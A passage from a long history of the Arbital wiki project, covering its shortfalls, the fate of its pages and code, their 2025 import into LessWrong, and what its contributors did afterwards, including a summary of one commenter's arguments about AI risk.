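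Yudkowsky disputed this, pointing to incentives for writers that he had designed but nobody had built. Two readers asked him to describe them. His long design document was still unpublished, so the readers could not judge whether the incentives would have worked.

Another commenter went further, adapting G. K. Chesterton's remark about Christianity to say that Arbital's design had been found difficult and left untried. Critical parts of it had never reached any product, so the commenter thought people could learn little, if anything, about the idea from the failure. Andreev accepted that there was a good case for this, but thought nobody could attempt it properly because the exact design was "locked inside Eliezer's head". Habryka agreed that the written material was not enough to reconstruct what Yudkowsky wanted. He said that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people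 would soon propose things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky could write the design down himself. A harsher reader thought that someone who cannot write a clear specification should not be running a software project.

Andreev's estimate that the team built about 15 per cent of the design supports Yudkowsky's view to a point, since rating and karma, the parts most likely to reward a writer, were in the missing 85 per cent. But the plan had put karma last. Andreev worked alone for about 15 months, and three people then worked together for four months under Yudkowsky's direction, or for nine or ten months counting up to the split. That comes to between two and four years of one programmer's time for 15 per cent of the design. At the same pace, the rest would have taken one programmer another 13 to 20 years, or a team of three roughly four to seven,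 and the team had money for one or two. Some features are much harder than others, so this projection could be far off. Still, it is hard to see how the company could have given the full design the trial its defenders wanted.

Andreev's conclusion goes further than his evidence. People declined to write for Arbital when it was slow, mostly closed to outsiders, and offered them little standing and few readers. That is good evidence that they would not write for Arbital as it was, but much weaker evidence that they would not do such work anywhere. Andreev conceded that the activity on the relaunched LessWrong was some evidence against him, but he still doubted that many people would build detailed models together, especially without their names attached.

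The team also left some cheap remedies untried. It considered paying writers but decided this would not scale, since a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours. A reader of *What's up with Arbital?* answered that payment did not need to scale, because it only had to produce enough pages to draw the first volunteers. At $50 an hour, a hundred such explanations would have cost $50,000, a sixth of the money raised in August 2016. One commenter under the postmortem thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month, and assumed he was deliberately holding people back until the product was ready.

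### What became of the pages and the code

In January 2018 Andreev was closing the company and planned to hand all its software and intellectual property to MIRI. He thought someone would probably release the code as open source, since several people, including an investor, had asked for this. A year earlier he had refused to release it while he was building a competing product, but had promised to do so if he ever stopped. One reader offered to write documentation and scripts so that anyone could run a copy. The code does not appear to have been released, and there seems to be no public repository.

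The pages fared better, at first because readers copied them. By June 2019 the site was so slow that emmab, in *Arbital Scrape V2*, published a plain HTML copy that people could browse on their own computers. Patrick Stevens, the most prolific of the mathematical volunteers, thanked emmab in the comments. He had asked for a copy of the data about a year before and been told it was too difficult. Another commenter argued that Arbital's special features had never added more than about 30 per cent to the value its content would have had on an ordinary site.

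GreaterWrong, an alternative LessWrong site designed for speed, also mirrored Arbital's pages. For years the mirror was the practical way to read them, although it lacked many of the original functions, including voting on claims and the controls for switching between lenses. On arbital.com, users eventually could not register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

When the LessWrong team imported the public pages in February 2025, it also rebuilt part of the software:

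| Arbital feature | On LessWrong since 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lenses | rebuilt as tabs, each with its own link |
| Likes | rebuilt; they are public and affect the order of pages, but not users' karma |
| Summaries | rebuilt; a writer can add several previews, which appear when a reader hovers over a link |
| Red links to pages that do not exist yet | rebuilt |
| Claims | restored from LessWrong's own earlier prediction feature, which was nearly identical |
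| Guides and paths, requisites, page speeds, relationships between pages | kept on imported pages, read-only |

On LessWrong, lenses now do more than serve different kinds of reader. Greatly improving a wiki page usually means overwriting another person's work, which that person often resists. On LessWrong, someone who thinks they can do better can write a new lens and leave the old text alone. Readers' likes decide the order of the tabs, so a better version can overtake the original. The site's index also ranks each page by its most popular lens, so a page that scores 30 but has a lens that scores 50 appears above a page that scores 40.

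The division between rebuilt and read-only features matches what Andreev told LessWrong's developers in 2018. He said he missed claims and link previews most, and a developer replied that he badly wanted to build both. Andreev had called requisites hard to copy. The imported pages still show the requisites and paths on which the 2016 team spent so much effort, but nobody can add either to a new page.

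The pages can still be read on LessWrong and GreaterWrong, and people can edit them, though the LessWrong team sets a higher bar for changes to the best ones, especially those in a single author's voice. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital* reproduces the old index of alignment pages and adds those on decision theory. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a selection, recommends work by Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others as deserving more readers than it got, and ranks the guides to Bayes's rule and logarithms among the best math teaching material online.

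## What the contributors did after Arbital

Oliver Habryka, who worked briefly at Arbital in early 2017, went on to run Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, where Arbital's pages are now hosted. *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the organisation with the version of LessWrong launched in 2017 and with the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research.

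Both sites started with a group of people who were already writing, which Arbital never had. LessWrong had years of posts and still had members, though fewer than before. The AI Alignment Forum took over from the Agent Foundations forum, whose researchers Andreev later wished he had brought onto his own software. In December 2016 Arbital had offered to become LessWrong's official replacement, but within a year Habryka's team was rebuilding LessWrong itself.

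Andreev did not seem to resent this. Posting as alexei, he wrote that he would love to see the new LessWrong carry out his plan and become a social network, though it has stayed a forum.

Lightcone depends heavily on donations. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give Lightcone a total of more than $3 million. Eric Rogstad, another former member of the Arbital team, is an adviser to SFF.

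### Rogstad

Rogstad went into financial software. According to his biography on SFF's website, the only source for most of this, he was a founding engineer at EverMarkets, which CoinList later bought. At CoinList he led development of a cryptocurrency exchange and a derivatives platform, which together handled billions of dollars in trades.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he takes part in the Initiative Committee, which doesn't take applications. According to the fund, the committee's members look for people who might advance their priorities and offer them either money for their general work or a project the committee has thought of. Proposals normally go to the fund's application rounds, where a changing group of independent assessors recommends which organisations should get money. The donors' priorities guide the assessors, who can also support work outside them. People can still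 message the committee at an address that contains the word "unresponsive".

Andrew Critch, a researcher, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. Critch, Tallinn and Rogstad hold the committee's discussions with two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or reject a grant. Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities, with comments from others.

SFF lists 28 grants by the committee for 2024, worth about $16.6 million and all funded by Tallinn. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Lightcone received $1.72 million for its general work. Four smaller grants, totalling $900,000, paid for prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would let AI chips enforce limits on how people use them. SFF does not explain how the committee made these decisions or when Rogstad joined it, so none of the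 grants can confidently be attributed to him.

According to the same biography, Rogstad will join the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives fellows funding and a mentor for four months to work on an empirical project, mostly with openly available models and public interfaces. It does not require previous experience. There seems to be no public record yet of Rogstad starting the programme or publishing a paper from it.

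### The ESRogs comments

The LessWrong account ESRogs is almost certainly Rogstad's. The username fits his name, and the profile reads "Engineer at CoinList.co. Donor to LW 2.0", although it doesn't give a full name. If the account is his, he helped pay for LessWrong 2.0, which succeeded where Arbital had not, and he has publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI.

ESRogs stated that disagreement most fully in a long comment on a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky took two ideas for granted. *Orthogonality* means that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* means that AIs with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. ESRogs accepted some forms of both but was not confident that they would matter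 for the systems people would actually build.

The argument starts from where ESRogs thought a modern AI system gets its ability, which was from compressing data and recognising patterns. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by predicting text, and ESRogs guessed that human brains become capable in much the same way, by predicting sensory input. On this view, deliberate planning is a fairly simple procedure that steers the pattern recogniser towards something useful, much as a person steers a language model by wording a request well.

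If that is right, developers can build intelligent systems that are not agents. They could get as much work as possible out of systems that only predict, and put off building agents that pursue open-ended goals and act on the results of their own actions. ESRogs wondered whether this just repeated the old case for "tool AI", which answers questions and does not act. But since nobody knew how to align a superintelligent agent, ESRogs thought avoiding agents might be easier than many people believed.

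The second half of the comment is about what an agent's goals refer to. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could be called an agent, but its goals concern positions on a board. ESRogs thought that making it vastly better at Go would give it no reason to seize more computers to think longer about its next move, because it does not model the outside world. ESRogs added a large caveat that developers train such a program on Go as particular hardware runs it, and differences between that version and the abstract game can produce clever, unexpected behaviour. ESRogs expected this to look like a short circuit, and did not expect the program to suddenly start caring about the whole universe.

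ESRogs then used one of Yudkowsky's own Arbital pages to sharpen the point. Yudkowsky had called an agent "efficient" relative to a person if that person can never systematically predict its mistakes. Anyone who thinks they have spotted a flaw in such an agent's plan is probably wrong. ESRogs admired the page but pointed out that this holds only for what the agent is trying to do. If someone plays chess against AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, but secretly cares only about having more pawns after ten moves, they might succeed, even though pawns are useful to AlphaZero too. AlphaZero will still win the game, but its opponent wasn't trying to win.

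An AI and a human need not conflict unless they want the same things, and instrumental convergence would push many AIs towards resources that no human needs. ESRogs concluded that people should worry a great deal about open-ended agents acting in the real world, and less about intelligence or agents in general.

The main difficulty with this conclusion, which ESRogs admitted in the same comment, is that people would build far more real-world agents than a random choice among possible programs would produce, because those are the useful ones. AI companies now do build them. ESRogs wrote that the more developers train systems as open-ended agents, the more likely they are to end up with a lethal problem. If developers train a model to plan and act, planning may also stop being a simple layer on top of a predictor, and the first half of the argument depends on that separation. The reasoning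 works better as advice about what to build than as a reason to expect things to go well.

ESRogs also disagreed with Yudkowsky about forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had published a report that estimated when AI might transform the world, using the computing power of the human brain and of all of evolution as reference points. Yudkowsky attacked the approach. ESRogs replied that someone who did not know whether to expect human-level AI in one year or in 10,000 should learn a lot from those figures. The figures don't show how efficiently AI systems use computation compared with brains, but a forecaster can put a probability distribution on that too. ESRogs added that this was what "an Eliezer-informed Bayesian rationalist" ought to do.

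In another exchange, about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps, ESRogs suggested that the answer depends on how lumpy the discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. More people working on a problem should make progress smoother. Startups can seem to leap ahead, but even the most successful are small compared with the world economy, and at the time of writing none had reached a value of a trillion dollars within a decade. ESRogs left the question open, since the discoveries might be lumpy enough to cause jumps anyway.

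Some of the comments are more technical. One responds to work on "deductive estimation", which means estimating a quantity from arguments that fall short of a proof. A researcher had written that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can have all three desired properties. ESRogs asked whether one could train a model to satisfy them approximately, by penalising it for violating them, but worried that the trained model might itself be deceptive. This comment is closer to alignment research than anything else Rogstad is known to have written, and it makes his later interest in a research fellowship less surprising.

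### Andreev

Andreev's public writing after Arbital is scattered and shows no later job in AI safety. In 2018, while people were still discussing the failure, he used his alexei account to warn anyone who wanted to revive the project. He thought the idea had become "extremely sticky" because it seemed so obviously good. He advised them to find a problem that people really wanted solved, and would ideally pay for, and only then to see whether any part of Arbital helped. He also thought someone pursuing their own project in the area would have a better chance than someone trying to finish Yudkowsky's.

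LessWrong's developers did roughly what he advised when they took over lenses to solve a problem that their own wiki already had.

Andreev also agreed with a commenter that rationalists somewhat underrate experience and knowledge of a field compared with general reasoning skills. He told another reader that he had gone back to taking people as they are instead of judging them by how they ought to behave, a mistake he said he would not repeat.

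He also wrote about cryptocurrency, including why he had once been attracted to Tezos, a blockchain project that raised money by selling digital tokens. Its developers used the programming language OCaml, which he took as a sign that they were serious about provably correct code. Nobody he read disputed the technology, and the team seemed credible before its members fell out. He had not tried to understand the system in detail, but he thought these signs were enough at a time when much worse projects were making a lot of money. He added that he might not buy it now.

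Andreev also wrote about meditation. He believed that most people teach mindfulness badly, that some people who have meditated for years have made little progress because they are still doing it wrong, and that a beginner needs about six months to notice results. As possible evidence, he described an experiment that his brother took part in at college. A doctoral student flashed letters on a screen for about 20 milliseconds each and asked people to count the As and Bs. The student expected them to miss an A or B that came straight after one they had noticed. Andreev's brother, who had been meditating for at least a year, scored three standard deviations above the average. One person's score cannot show that meditation was the cause, especially without a score from before he started, but Andreev made the testable prediction that other people who practise insight meditation would also do well.

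In an undated comment, he said an article on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, was very useful for what he was working on, but he didn't say what that was. In July 2020 he gave a talk for LessWrong users.

### Bruylant

Eric Bruylant left few public traces under his own name. He doesn't mention a later job in AI safety in his 22 comments on the EA Forum. The most substantial project he described there was a cheap place for effective altruists to live and work. His *Update on the new EA hub* has no clear date, but its readers refer to political events and exchange rates in Brazil that fit 2016, so he probably wrote it while he was still helping Arbital.

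He wanted to buy a hotel in a country with low living costs and convert it. Donors who lived there could give away more of their income, startups could survive longer on the same money, and researchers would need smaller grants. He made a spreadsheet of possible countries and, with a collaborator, a survey to find out who would come. Between four and ten people would move in first and set the place up. He expected a group of 15 to 30 would then start to attract others from around the world.

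Several readers doubted the plan. One pointed out that parts of the United States are also cheap, and had seen a mansion with more than 40 rooms for sale at $500,000. Bruylant answered that food and help would still cost more there and that American visas were hard to get. Another reader feared the group would spend so long comparing countries that nobody would move, and suggested that those who were free to go should try somewhere. Bruylant thought this made sense for them, but he preferred to plan because he couldn't move for at least six months and thought people who arrived separately were more likely to drift apart.

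A third reader argued that cities with the right culture are expensive because so many people want to live in them. Bruylant thought a group could build the culture itself by bringing in people who already shared the ideas. Arbital had faced a similar problem with its writers. In 2018 a hotel for effective altruists opened in Blackpool, an inexpensive English seaside town. SFF recommended $646,000 in 2026 for the charity that runs it, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research. It is unclear whether Bruylant's proposal influenced the hotel's founder.

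Bruylant also explained on the forum why he hesitated to take the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a share of his income to effective charities. He worried that the pledge separated people who donate from people who do good in other ways. He was considering a stricter commitment to devote all his time and money to whatever he expected to do the most good, except what he and those close to him needed to stay healthy, productive and stable. Someone at Giving What We Can had told him that his plans were within the spirit of the pledge, but he wanted a promise he could keep to the letter.

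### The writers

Apart from Yudkowsky, the people who wrote most about AI on Arbital already worked on AI or soon would. Nate Soares stayed at MIRI and became its president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

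Among the volunteers who wrote mainly about mathematics, Jaime Sevilla Molina has had the most visible career in AI research. He co-founded and directed Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems and uses it to make forecasts. SFF's Initiative Committee gave Epoch $600,000 in 2024. Alex Appel, who started Arbital's page on logical induction, later worked with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn in a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully.

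The published accounts of Arbital give no information about Stephanie Zolayvar's career after she left in 2017, and the volunteer Patrick Stevens appears in them again only as a reader asking for a copy of the pages. Yuan, who had preferred answering questions on Math StackExchange to writing for Arbital, had one of the same difficulties on the new LessWrong. Having to choose a topic was part of what kept him from writing posts there.
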